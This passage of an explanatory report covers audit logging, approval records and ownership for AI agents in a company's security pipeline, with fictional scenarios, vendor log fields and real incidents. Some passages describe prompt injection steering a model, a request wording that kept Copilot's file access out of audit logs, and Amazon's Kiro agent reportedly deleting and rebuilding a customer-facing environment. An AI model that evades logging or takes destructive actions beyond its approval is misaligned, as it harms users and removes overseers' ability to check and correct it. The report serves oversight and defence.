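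The stated reason is still worth keeping because Tomas may have relied on it. It can also expose a mistake, such as a mention of a country that isn't in the sign-in history. In guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate, six national cyber agencies recommend flagging differences between an agent's stated intent and its actions. They also recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

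To learn more about the cause, the company can run the saved input again with one piece removed. If the model proposes disabling Priya's account with the email but proposes nothing without it, the email probably mattered, whatever reason the model gave. The company should run each version many times, because the same input can produce different outputs. The test also requires the original text, since nobody can reconstruct an email from its fingerprint.

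### Runs that nobody requested

At 2:10 a.m. there is no Tomas to put in record 4. If the form has a compulsory "requester" field, somebody will be tempted to fill it with the engineer who set up the pipeline. The company should replace the fourth record instead:

```text
4. STANDING AUTHORISATION   written by the policy gate
   Case:           7802
   Time:           02:10:09
   Authorisation:  SA-3, end a user's sessions, version 1
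   Approved by:    Mei Tan, head of security operations
   Approved on:    1 October 2026
   Ends:           31 December 2026
   Conditions:     all met
   Started by:     alert in case 7802
   Requester:      none
```

This accurately records that Mei Tan approved a class of actions and that an alert started this one. The company also needs to keep every version of SA-3 for as long as it keeps records that refer to SA-3. Otherwise, someone could widen the authorisation in November and make an improper action in October look as if it had been allowed.

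The log should never show "Requester: none" when a person made the request but the system failed to identify them. Microsoft warns that when people can reach an agent without signing in through Entra, audit records can't be tied to a specific user. An outsider's request could then look like a scheduled run. Naming the alert that started the run prevents this confusion, because no alert would have triggered an outsider's request.

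AU-10 is hard to satisfy in its strict sense here because no individual performed the action, but the company can make it difficult for Mei Tan to deny signing the authorisation. If the approval service only writes her name in a database, any administrator of that service could have written it. A digital signature made with a key on her own device is stronger evidence, although someone else could have had the device. The same applies to Tomas's approvals.

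### What Microsoft and Amazon record

#### Microsoft's two logs

Microsoft splits the records for its Conditional Access agent between two products. Entra's audit log records changes to sign-in policies. Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, records administrative actions and people's conversations in Security Copilot, the product the agent belongs to. An investigator who opens only Entra's log will see the policy change but not the conversation, so investigators need access to both.

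According to Microsoft, the "Initiated by (actor)" field in Entra's entry gives the name of the user who started the agent, and a separate list of policies marks those the agent created or modified. This may not hold for newer installations, where the agent has its own identity, so a customer should check the field after a harmless test change.

Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent about whether Entra's log identifies agents. In its manual for Azure in China, Microsoft describes an `agentType` property that distinguishes an agent identity, its template and its user account from ordinary software and people. The property can appear on the party that started an action, the party that performed it and the target. But in an FAQ, Microsoft says audit logs don't distinguish agents by default and advises looking up each account's identifier to find out what kind of account it is. The property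 may be newer than the advice, or may not be available everywhere.

Even where the property exists, it is easy to miss. Microsoft's programming interface returns two of the property's values, including the one for an agent's user account, only when the request contains a particular header. A company that copies the log to its own store without that header could lose those values. According to Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic*, a team also has to update its existing alert rules and dashboards because they don't recognise the new values in sign-in logs.

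Purview's records come closer to record 2. Microsoft lists fields for the agent and its version, the model's name, version and supplier, and the files or emails that the AI opened. Another field flags any of those items in which Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection. The software can miss an attack, so an item without the flag isn't necessarily safe. The record identifies the prompt and the response by number but doesn't include their text.

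These records describe interactions with users, and the invented company's pipeline usually has no user. If its code calls another supplier's model directly, Purview may not log the call. The pipeline therefore has to write record 2 itself.

#### Amazon's fields for borrowed authority

Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, logs account activity in a service called CloudTrail. Programs on AWS usually act by borrowing a role, which is a set of permissions with temporary credentials. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* explains the fields that record who borrowed it. If the pipeline also blocked a stolen cloud key on Tomas's behalf, part of the entry could look like this:

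```json
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::123456789012:assumed-role/triage-agent/case-7731",
  "sessionContext": {
    "sessionIssuer": { "type": "Role", "userName": "triage-agent" },
    "sourceIdentity": "tomas"
  }
}
```

The last part of the `arn` line is a session name, which the program chooses when it assumes the role. The pipeline uses the case number, its correlation identifier, as the session name, so the number appears in every CloudTrail entry from that session. The `sourceIdentity` field records the person or program responsible for the request, and AWS keeps recording it if the program uses one role to assume another. An administrator can make the field compulsory. In that case, the pipeline should enter its own name for an unattended run, not Tomas's.

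Several other fields cover particular kinds of caller.

| CloudTrail field | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| `onBehalfOf` | The user for whom a program made the call, if the user comes from AWS's central sign-in service | Users from elsewhere |
| `invokedBy` | The AWS service that made the call | The person or alert that set it off |
| `invokedByDelegate` | The AWS account of an outside supplier using temporary access | Which of the supplier's employees or agents acted |
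| `inScopeOf` | The resource that received the credentials, such as one small program running on AWS | Why the program ran |

In the 2:10 policy change, two programs shared an account. If both had run on AWS under one role, `inScopeOf` might have shown which program held the credentials. But AWS marks the field as optional, so giving each program its own role is safer.

The field for suppliers, `invokedByDelegate`, prevents the more serious mistake of blaming someone else for a supplier's action. In AWS's example, an outside supplier acts through a role named Alice, and only this field distinguishes the entry from a record of Alice's own work. If a company's search tool drops the field, the supplier's action will appear to be Alice's.

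CloudTrail's caller fields suit delegation better than the single actor name in Microsoft's description of its Conditional Access agent. But none of the fields described here records the gate's rule, the standing authorisation or the fingerprint of the model's output, so a company using either platform still has to write records 2, 3 and 4 itself.

### Protecting the records

An attacker who controls the pipeline will want to remove the evidence, so the pipeline is allowed to add records but not change or delete them. The six agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete log records until a person has reviewed it. The invented company can have the pipeline send each record to a small service, which adds its own timestamp and saves the record to the store.

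A hash chain makes later changes visible. When the service saves a record, it calculates a fingerprint from the record's contents and the previous record's fingerprint:

fingerprint of record *n* = *H*(contents of record *n*, fingerprint of record *n* − 1)

*H* is a standard function, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same result. If someone changes "tomas" to "mei" in record 400, the record no longer matches its fingerprint or the one used in record 401. Deleting a record from the middle also breaks the chain.

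Someone who can rewrite the entire store can change record 400 and recalculate every later fingerprint in the chain, and deleting the last fifty records leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. The company can catch both by sending the latest fingerprint and the number of records every few minutes to a separate system run by different administrators. An attacker could still alter records added since the company last sent them. Keeping a full second copy of the log also lets the company restore missing records. Shah and Kathrotia assume that nobody who runs the store will rewrite it, so a company that worries about its own administrators needs that second copy.

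The chain also can't prove that a record was true when the service saved it. An attacker who controls the pipeline's code can submit a false model call, and the chain will preserve it. This is one reason to have the detection tool, the gate, the approval service and the directory each write its own record, since the attacker would need to control all of them to make the false records agree. Shah and Kathrotia also acknowledge that an attacker could flood the log with events or steer an agent towards an action that nothing logs.

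### Records that never reach the log

#### Losing records when programs write at once

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured how many records disappear when several programs write to the same log file at once. Two programs lost 9.66% of records, four lost 21.93% and eight lost 31.32%. Twelve lines were also damaged, and the software skipped them without warning when it read the file back, so nobody would have known that the log was incomplete unless a separate check counted them.

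The same system recorded everything in a test that handled one event at a time. A team that tests its pipeline one alert at a time could therefore conclude that its log is complete.

At the invented company, records 2, 3 and 4 would probably share a log, while the detection tool and the directory keep their own. If each record had an independent 9.66% chance of disappearing, all three would survive in about 74% of cases. If the chance were 31.32%, all three would survive in about 32%. With 120 alerts a day, the programs would rarely write at the same moment, so the company's usual losses should be far lower. But a large phishing campaign would produce many cases at once, which is when the company would most need a complete log.

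Jing fixed the problem by making each program lock the file, write its record in one operation and wait until the computer had saved it to disk. In five repetitions with one, two, four and eight writers, no records were lost, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The extra time hardly matters for a pipeline that spends seconds waiting for a model. These figures come from one researcher testing one program on one Windows computer, so other logs may lose more records or none. A hash chain needs a lock or a single receiving service in any case, because two programs writing at once could both build on the same previous fingerprint.

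The gate should save its decision before the playbook runs, and refuse the action if it can't save it. A crash in between would leave a decision with no matching change, which an investigator can see. If the playbook ran first, a crash could leave a disabled account with no explanation. Refusing unlogged actions lets an attacker stop the pipeline by blocking the log, so a logging failure should alert an analyst immediately. The company can find other gaps by comparing the gate's log with the directory's.

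#### The Copilot audit gap of 2025

A log can also omit an action because of how a person words a request. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's documents, sometimes summarised a file without the audit log showing that it had done so. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that he could cause this just by asking Copilot not to link to the file. An employee planning to join a competitor could have read confidential documents this way without creating the usual record.

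Korman found by chance that the log was unreliable while testing a product that relied on it. This suggests that ordinary users could have triggered the gap by accident. He later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the problem a year earlier.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that it would finish the repair on 17 August and had no plans to inform customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Microsoft informed neither the affected customers nor the public. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) then independently ran a single test of the repair, using the kind of request that had caused the problem. It asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference, and this time the audit record included the files. The repair doesn't help investigators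 with gaps in older records, and customers who never heard about the flaw may still treat those records as complete.

Neither Pistachio nor Office 365 for IT Pros gives the technical cause. Since the link in the answer determined whether the access was logged, logging seems to have depended on the content of Copilot's reply. A security pipeline can avoid this dependence by having the code that fetches a document record the access before the model produces any output.

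#### Changes to the logging itself

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in late August and September 2025, Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, did not log four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft's manual listed as logged. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's sign-in requirement, switched off the log of its conversations, published the new version and questioned it anonymously, without leaving an audit record of the changes.

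Microsoft repaired the logging in early October, and Datadog confirmed that all four kinds of change appeared in the logs. By 13 November, two of them had stopped appearing reliably: the removal of the sign-in requirement and the change to conversation logging. These are probably the two that an attacker would most like to hide. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem, while Datadog still observed it. Datadog sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in such findings, but Microsoft had reproduced the original fault itself.

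The invented company can't repair a supplier's log, but it can test the log instead of relying on the manual. It should make each important kind of change once, including switching off logging, and check that an entry appears. It should repeat the test after the supplier updates the product, because an update may stop the log from recording some changes.

### Size, privacy and retention

The six agencies warn that agents' long reasoning and large amounts of context can produce very large logs, much of them repetitive and loosely structured. The invented company's pipeline avoids most of this. If the model reads 20 kilobytes of text per alert, 120 alerts a day produce less than one gigabyte a year. A tool-calling agent that takes fifty steps per alert and sends 200 kilobytes each time would produce about 1.2 gigabytes a day, or nearly 440 gigabytes a year. Most of that would be the same text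 resent at every step, so the software can save each distinct piece once and refer to it afterwards by its fingerprint.

Searching the log can become too slow before storing it becomes a problem. Jing's system searched the whole log whenever it needed to check a past decision. At 50,000 records, finding the oldest one took 676 milliseconds, and finding a new one took about 164. Reading backwards from the end cut the time for a new record to less than a millisecond, but finding the oldest still took 228. At three records per alert, the invented company would reach 50,000 records in about 139 days. The gate should therefore keep a separate list of unused approvals instead of searching the log for them.

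Privacy is the harder problem, because to explain one decision about Priya, the company may have to keep her email, a month of her sign-ins and the places she signed in from. The investigators who need the five short records don't always need this extra material. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store and replacing identifiers in the main log with keyed fingerprints, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. An ordinary fingerprint would hardly protect a staff number, because anyone could calculate the fingerprints of all 4,000 numbers and find the match.

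Storing the text separately from the log also lets the company delete them at different times. It could keep the five records for a year and the full text for six months. Deleting the text doesn't break the hash chain, since the chain contains only the text's fingerprint. But once the text is deleted, nobody can rerun the model without the email to test whether the email steered it, so the company should keep the text of any case under investigation.

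If an attacker persuades the model to overlook an attack, the evidence is left in a closed alert, so the company should keep the text of closed alerts as long as the text of other alerts. If an agent carries memories from one case to another, the company also has to keep the text behind each memory for as long as the agent uses that memory, or nobody will be able to trace a false memory to its source.

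Keeping more text also creates a legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros describes the law firm Redgrave's concern that the other side in a lawsuit could demand files that records show Copilot opened for a user, even those it opened only briefly while searching. A pipeline that reads hundreds of reported emails would create a similar record.

### Which legal duties apply

Three sets of rules are most likely to come up when a company asks how long it must keep these records and what they must contain.

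| Rules | Who has to follow them | What they require of logs | Shortest retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and users of high-risk AI systems | Automatic recording of events throughout the system's life | Six months |
| DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance | Banks, insurers and most other financial firms | Identifiable users, protection from tampering, and detection of logging failures | The firm sets a period based on its risks |
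| PCI DSS, the card-payment industry's security standard | Organisations that handle card data or can affect its security | User, event, time, outcome, origin and affected item | Twelve months, with the latest three ready to search |

The AI Act's logging duties probably don't cover the invented company's pipeline, even once the rules for high-risk systems take effect, because protecting office accounts isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does include safety components in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and critical digital services, although according to Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital doesn't create an exemption by itself. An electricity company would also find it much harder to rely on Recital 55 if its security pipeline could shut down a turbine, because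 of the word "solely".

A company can also bring its pipeline onto the high-risk list by using it for something new. The list includes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour at work. If managers began using the model's assessments of suspicious sign-ins to judge staff, the company would need legal advice on whether the high-risk duties apply.

DORA is more likely to affect a pipeline directly, because it applies whether or not the software uses AI. Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which sets out its detailed rules, requires financial firms to limit shared accounts as far as possible and to ensure that users are identifiable for their actions at all times. It doesn't specify how this applies to an AI agent. Giving the agent its own identity and recording Tomas's approval or Mei Tan's authorisation is a reasonable way to comply, while the shared account behind the 2:10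 policy change would be hard to defend. The regulation also requires firms to synchronise their clocks to a reliable source.

PCI DSS is a contractual standard, not a law, but businesses that accept cards usually have to follow it. It would apply to the invented company's directory if the directory controlled access to systems that handle card data. The standard's list of required details is close to AU-3's, so record 5 would cover most of it. Retention needs more attention because Microsoft keeps Purview's audit records for AI applications from other suppliers for only 180 days, and only if the customer pays for them. A company that relied on those records as its card-payment audit log would have to copy them elsewhere before they expired.

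Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, logs about identifiable employees are personal data, and a company may keep them only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. A duty to keep audit records for twelve months can justify keeping the five short records about Priya for that time, but it doesn't automatically justify keeping her email.

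## Naming who answers for the pipeline and its changes

A complete log helps an investigator work out what caused a change and who permitted it. The company has to decide separately, and in advance, who answers for the change.

Suppose Tomas approves the request to disable Priya's account, and it turns out she was at her desk all morning. The database that matches network addresses to countries had an outdated entry, so her ordinary sign-in looked foreign. The outdated entry and the model's proposal caused the mistake, and Tomas's approval was reasonable given what was on his screen. The workflow owner is still responsible for restoring Priya's access, explaining to her what happened, finding out how many other people the bad entry affected and getting it corrected.

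People often use the answer to one of these questions to answer another. Saying "the AI did it" identifies a cause but not who let the AI do it. Disciplining Tomas would make him answer for address data he has never seen.

Finding the cause can also take a long time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical group of agents that share the work of approving payments or updating records. When the result is wrong, each agent has made only a small part of the decision, and it is hard to tell which component or design choice was at fault. If a company waits to find the cause before naming an owner, nobody is in charge in the meantime.

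### How a change ends up with no author

Suppose the invented company had built its automation more casually, starting with a playbook that blocks network addresses.

1. In March 2024 Daniel, who ran network security, approved the playbook. If an address failed more than 500 sign-ins in an hour, the software would block it at the firewall for a day, unless it belonged to one of the company's offices. Daniel left in 2025, and the playbook kept its "approved" label.
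2. In February 2026 an engineer replaced the fixed rule with a model that reads the alerts and picks the address to block. The playbook's steps stayed the same, so the engineer recorded the work as a software update and nobody asked for a new approval. The exemption for offices was part of the old rule and disappeared with it.
3. One Monday in October, everyone at the Leeds office had to choose a new password. Their phones kept trying the old ones, and failed sign-ins piled up from the office's address. The model proposed blocking that address. It also wrote the ticket, with the justification "Password attack from a single address. Standard containment under approved playbook 9."
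4. The pipeline sent the request through a shared service account, so the firewall's log shows only that account.
5. The ticketing system rejects tickets with no approver, so the code that connects it to the pipeline entered "system". Another product might have entered the engineer who installed the agent.

Three hundred people in Leeds lose access to the company's systems. An auditor who opens the ticket finds an approved playbook, a reason, a valid credential and a completed approver field. But the rule Daniel approved would not have blocked the office, the engineer thought of the work as an update, and "system" does not identify a person. Nobody chose to block Leeds or accepted the risk that a model might.

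Giving the agent its own account would show which software blocked the office. It wouldn't show who had let a model choose the address.

This can happen without the model deceiving anyone. Hundreds of failed sign-ins from one address do look like a password attack, and the company had approved playbook 9. A program that picked addresses at random and filled in a template would have left the same records. The problem is that the form accepts the proposer's own text as the justification and a piece of software as the approver, so a more honest model wouldn't fix it. An attacker could exploit the same gap by deliberately failing sign-ins over the guest wi-fi from the office car park.

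### The same change with named owners

Now suppose the company had assigned four roles before the engineer touched the playbook.

| Role | Who holds it | What they answer for | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow owner | Leila, who runs security automation | The pipeline's results, from the alert to the change | Switch the pipeline off |
| Owner of the agent identity | Omar, in the identity team | The agent's account, credentials and permissions | Disable the account |
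| Approver | Mei Tan for standing authorisations, Tomas for single actions | The decision to accept those conditions or that action | Refuse |
| Owner of the affected system | Ruth, who runs the network, for the firewall | What software may change there, and how to restore it | Undo a change and withdraw the pipeline's access |

In February, replacing the rule with a model ends the playbook's authorisation, so Leila has to request a new one. Ruth reads the draft, notices that it no longer excludes the company's offices, and refuses to agree until it excludes them again. Mei Tan signs the corrected version for three months and later renews it.

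In October, the phones in Leeds produce the same failures. The office changed its internet supplier on Friday, and nobody has added its new address to the list of offices. The policy gate therefore lets the block through, and 300 people lose access again.

Naming owners hasn't prevented the mistake, but it has made clear who should respond. The ticket shows no requester, a standing authorisation signed by Mei Tan, and Leila as the workflow owner. The help desk calls Leila, who pauses the playbook, and Ruth removes the block. Neither first has to work out whether the phones, the model or the list was at fault. Leila later finds that nobody tells her team when an office changes address, and arranges for the gate to read Ruth's live list instead of a copy.

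| Question | With vague ownership | With named owners |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the block? | Old passwords on phones, the model's choice and a lost exemption | Old passwords on phones, the model's choice and an outdated list |
| Who permitted it? | "System" | Mei Tan, for this class of blocks, with Ruth's agreement |
| Who answers for it? | Each team points to another | Leila |

A small company may have to give one person several roles. Leila could own the agent's account as well as the workflow, but she shouldn't approve her own authorisations.

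The pipeline's owner needs authority that matches her responsibility, including the power to stop the pipeline. Otherwise, she would be blamed for actions she couldn't stop. Lack of this power may be a common weakness. *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, reports that 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident.

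The six agencies recommend that an organisation's policies define legal accountability and risk ownership for its agents. They also recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent that isn't in it. The company can go further and refuse access to an agent whose registry entry has no current owner. If an owner is missing, the pipeline then stops on an ordinary working day, when the gap is easier to fix than during an incident.

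If one agent may pass its authority to another, the agencies want an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. Without that chain, an investigator could trace a change to the second agent but not from there to Mei Tan.

### When an owner leaves

Daniel's departure did no harm on the day he left. It mattered sixteen or so months later, when nobody remembered what he had agreed to. The company can prevent this with a few rules:

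- Every role has a deputy who has agreed to take over.
- An owner who resigns hands over each agent before the last working day, as they would a laptop.
- If nobody has accepted the role by then, the pipeline can only advise until somebody does.
- A new workflow owner reads every standing authorisation within 30 days, and any that they don't ask the approver to renew comes to an end.
- When an approver leaves, their successor has the same 30 days to sign the authorisations again or let them lapse.

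Somebody who still works at the company should be willing to defend the pipeline's changes, because a standing authorisation produces new ones every night. Some decisions do still hold after the person who made them leaves, as with a contract signed by a former director, and Daniel's approval remains good evidence of what the company accepted in 2024. Limiting the pipeline to advice would leave accounts less protected at night, so the company could let it keep ending sessions for two weeks while it finds a new owner.

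#### How Microsoft's sponsors work

Microsoft Entra has separate built-in roles for an agent's owners, who handle its settings and credentials, and its sponsors, who decide whether the company still needs it and what access it should have. In an incident, a sponsor may judge whether the agent's behaviour was expected and authorise suspending it. Anyone who creates an agent identity must name a person or group of people as its sponsor, whereas owners are optional and can be other software.

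Requiring every agent to have a sponsor doesn't guarantee that the sponsor has accepted the role. If an employee creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Entra makes that employee the sponsor, unless they hold one of the administrator roles for agents. An engineer who creates an agent just to test it could therefore become accountable for it by default.

Groups weaken the arrangement further because every member of a sponsoring group has a sponsor's rights. An agent may have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups. A company could satisfy the rule by naming its whole security department, but then no particular person would be responsible for responding. Microsoft (2026) has since narrowed the types of group that new agents may use, but groups assigned earlier still work. A company can still name individuals instead, such as one person and a deputy.

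According to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, Entra automatically transfers sponsorship to a sponsor's manager when the sponsor leaves. This is better than leaving a former employee's name in place, but the manager may never have heard of the agent. The company should therefore treat the transfer as temporary until the manager accepts the role or passes it on.

Microsoft's description of sponsors also contradicts itself on whether they can re-enable a disabled agent. One passage lists enabling an agent among the things a sponsor can do, but another allows only owners to re-enable a disabled one. A company should test whether a sponsor can do so, using a harmless agent, before an emergency.

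Even a conscientious sponsor covers only part of Leila's role. Sponsorship is tied to the agent's account, so it doesn't show who approved replacing a fixed rule with a model, or whether Ruth agreed to let software change her firewall.

### Changes that end an approval

The engineer's February update changed who or what made the decision, but the company's change process covered only the playbook's steps. A list of events that require fresh authorisation closes that gap.

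| Event | Why the old approval no longer fits | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or model version | It may make different choices from the same alerts | Workflow owner and approver |
| A new prompt | The model may judge severity differently | Workflow owner and approver |
| A new tool or playbook | Nobody has considered the new action | They and the owner of the affected system |
| A new permission, a wider list of targets or a higher cap | The worst case is larger | They, the system's owner and the owner of the agent identity |
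| A new source of text for the model to read | Outsiders may have a new way to steer it | Workflow owner and approver |

The company shouldn't rely on engineers to remember the list. It can write the approved set-up into the authorisation:

```text
Standing authorisation: block an outside network address
Workflow owner:  Leila, security automation
Approved by:     Mei Tan, head of security operations
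Agreed by:       Ruth, for the firewall
Model:           supplier, name and exact version
Prompt:          template 9, fingerprint 5e02...
Tools:           block address, open ticket
Limits:          no company office, 10 addresses a day,
                 each block ends after one day
Ends:            after three months, or when any line above changes
```

Before each action, the gate compares these lines with the running set-up. If they differ, the pipeline may only advise. This works well for prompts, tools and limits, which the company controls. For a model on a supplier's servers, the gate can check only the version the supplier reports.

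If correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt required three signatures and took a week, engineers would put off corrections or bypass the approval process. The company could let Leila approve a prompt change alone when the old and new versions make the same proposals on a few hundred saved alerts. A change that only reduces what the pipeline can do, such as lowering a cap, needs no approval.

The six agencies are stricter about the software that goes into such systems, saying organisations should include only components that the owner "fully understands and accepts the risks of". Nobody fully understands a large language model, so a literal reading would rule out every pipeline fed by one. A workable reading is that Leila should understand and accept the worst that the gate would let the model do.

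### The Kiro incident at Amazon

In December 2025, some AWS customers lost the use of Cost Explorer, which shows them their spending. Two months later, the Financial Times linked the interruption to Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon makes, sells and uses. Amazon disputed the story. The agent wasn't responding to a security alert, but the dispute over permission, approval and blame would have been much the same if the agent had been.

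The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* recounts in full the newspaper's claims, which came from four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it chose to delete the environment it was working on and rebuild it. According to the newspaper, AWS treated such tools as an extension of their operator, with the same permissions.

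Amazon called the event "user error" and said a misconfigured role caused it. It added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

| Point | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Extent | A system that customers used | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Permissions | Kiro had its operator's permissions | The engineer's role was broader than expected |
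| Second approval | Not required, although it normally would be | Peer review for production access became mandatory afterwards |
| A second AWS incident | Yes, involving Amazon Q Developer, another AI tool | "Entirely false" |

The two accounts of the permissions are consistent. If Kiro used the engineer's role, and that role was too broad, then Kiro's permissions were too broad. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have deleted the same system, but that doesn't show that a person would have chosen to. Calling it "user error" also leaves out whoever configured the role.

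Amazon's new peer review requirement also gives some support to its critics, since it suggests that review wasn't mandatory before. But it doesn't prove that the missing review caused the interruption, because companies often tighten several things at once after an incident.

Much of what an investigator would want to know isn't public. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting, but didn't say whether the engineer had approved the deletion or turned those requests off. It also didn't identify who had set up the role or who was supposed to check it. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't defined "peer" or made clear whether the new review covers access by an agent.

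Amazon's public statements also leave the second incident unclear. According to The Decoder, Amazon said before its flat denial that the incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". An AWS statement described safeguards introduced "following these events", in the plural. Perhaps something happened that Amazon doesn't count as affecting AWS.

A later dispute concerned Amazon's shopping website, which had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer run of incidents, and that someone deleted the phrase before a meeting about them. Amazon said only one incident involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) also quotes the company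 as saying the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error spread too far.

If Amazon's description is accurate, the agent only advised and a person made the change, so a log of the change would presumably show an employee doing routine work. An investigator would need a record of the advice to find the wiki page. The page also needed an owner responsible for correcting or removing it.

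### One owner or several

There is a good case for sharing responsibility among teams, because security staff understand the attack, the identity team understands the account, and the finance department knows when its director can't be locked out. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a survey report for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, finds that responsibility for agents' access is scattered across departments. Baron doesn't regard this as a sign of immaturity in itself.

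A single owner can also become a scapegoat for decisions made higher up. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and was tracking adoption closely. If executives push staff to use an agent, it is unfair for one engineer to answer alone for the consequences.

The argument against shared ownership is that each team can reasonably expect another to act. After the Leeds block, the security team could say the firewall belonged to the network team, and the network team could say the playbook belonged to security. Baron warns that unclear ownership can delay decisions and complicate repairs. This is plausible, but the survey recorded people's descriptions of their arrangements, not repair times, so it can't show how much delay shared ownership causes.

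The company can get most of both benefits by keeping one workflow owner but sharing the work and the power to object. Ruth, Omar, Mei Tan and Leila can each stop the pipeline. Only Leila can restart it, and she needs the agreement of whoever stopped it. If she asks for night cover and an executive refuses to pay for it, she should record the refusal, and the executive then answers for the risk of going without it.

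#### The supplier's share

Suppliers tend to put responsibility on the customer. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that users "need to configure which actions Kiro can take". That is partly fair, because no supplier knows which of the invented company's accounts belong to engineers on call.

Only the supplier can explain what its tokens permit, keep its audit log complete, announce new model versions before customers receive them, and preserve its own records of an incident. A Railway customer says the company failed to explain what a token permitted before an agent deleted his database. The six agencies' advice has separate parts for developers, vendors and operators, so it doesn't leave everything to the organisation that runs the agent.

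Leila should get these duties written into the contract, along with the name of someone to call at night. If the supplier fails, she still answers to the people in Leeds, because they didn't choose the supplier and have no contract with it. She can then pursue the supplier on the company's behalf.

### What surveys say about tracing agents to people

Several surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many organisations would struggle to name the person behind an agent's action. Three of them come from the Cloud Security Alliance, and in each case a company that sells security products for AI agents paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

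Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports the most widely repeated figure, that 28% of respondents could reliably trace agents' actions across all their environments. The identity company Strata funded the online survey of 285 IT and security professionals (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Baron's figures come from a similar survey of 228 people for Aembit, detailed in Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports more of that survey's results. The security company Zenity sponsored the largest of the three surveys, which had 445 respondents and is covered in Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). ISACA's poll had more than 3,400 respondents and covered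 AI systems in general.

| Survey | Sponsor and sample | What respondents were asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | Strata, 285 | Reliably tracing agents' actions "to a human or system" | 28% in all environments, 46% in some, 9% not at all, 16% unsure |
| September and November 2025 | Zenity, 445 | The share of their agents with defined ownership | 15% said more than three quarters of their agents, 34% said 26–50% |
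| January 2026 | Aembit, 228 | Tracing an agent's actions to "the underlying context or initiator" | 25% strongly agreed that they could, 44% somewhat agreed |
| January 2026 | Aembit, 228 | Which team mainly decides how agents sign in and what they can access | Security 28%, development 21%, IT 19%, identity 9%, no clear owner 9% |
| January 2026 | Aembit, 228 | Who is responsible when an agent does something unintended | Security or IT 28%, development 25%, business 18%, unsure 15% |
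| 2026 | ISACA's own poll, over 3,400 | Who is ultimately responsible for AI | Board or executives 28%, head of IT or technology 18%, head of security 13%, don't know 20% |

In the Strata survey, 28% of respondents could trace agents' actions in every environment, while 69% in the Aembit survey agreed that they could trace them. The wording probably explains much of the gap, since someone who can trace actions in only some environments might well "somewhat agree" that they can trace them. The share of Aembit respondents who strongly agreed was 25%, close to Strata's 28%.

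The survey answers are also simplified in sponsors' summaries and in headlines. Strata says 28% can trace actions to "a human sponsor", but the Alliance's version also counts tracing them to a system. The share who can trace actions to a person every time therefore can't be higher than 28% of that sample, and may be a good deal lower. The Alliance's headline that over two thirds can't clearly distinguish agents from people is based on the 68% who didn't say they could do so "very clearly", some of whom may do it fairly well.

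None of the surveys sampled companies at random, checked anyone's logs, or covered only agents that carry out security responses. Respondents may also overestimate what they could reconstruct under pressure. In ISACA's poll, only 43% were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators.

The traceability questions also don't cover approval. A company could truthfully answer in either survey that it can trace the casual version of the Leeds block, because the records show an alert, a service account and an approver called "system".

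## Testing whether the controls work

The surveys recorded what people believed about their own logs. An assessor can check those beliefs by picking past changes and tracing them through the records, and can test the pipeline's other controls just as directly. The assessor should be someone who didn't build the pipeline.

| Test | Method | Pass mark | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Pick 60 past changes at random and find the alert, model output, rule and authorising person behind each | All 60 succeed | Records that don't connect, or a change nobody authorised |
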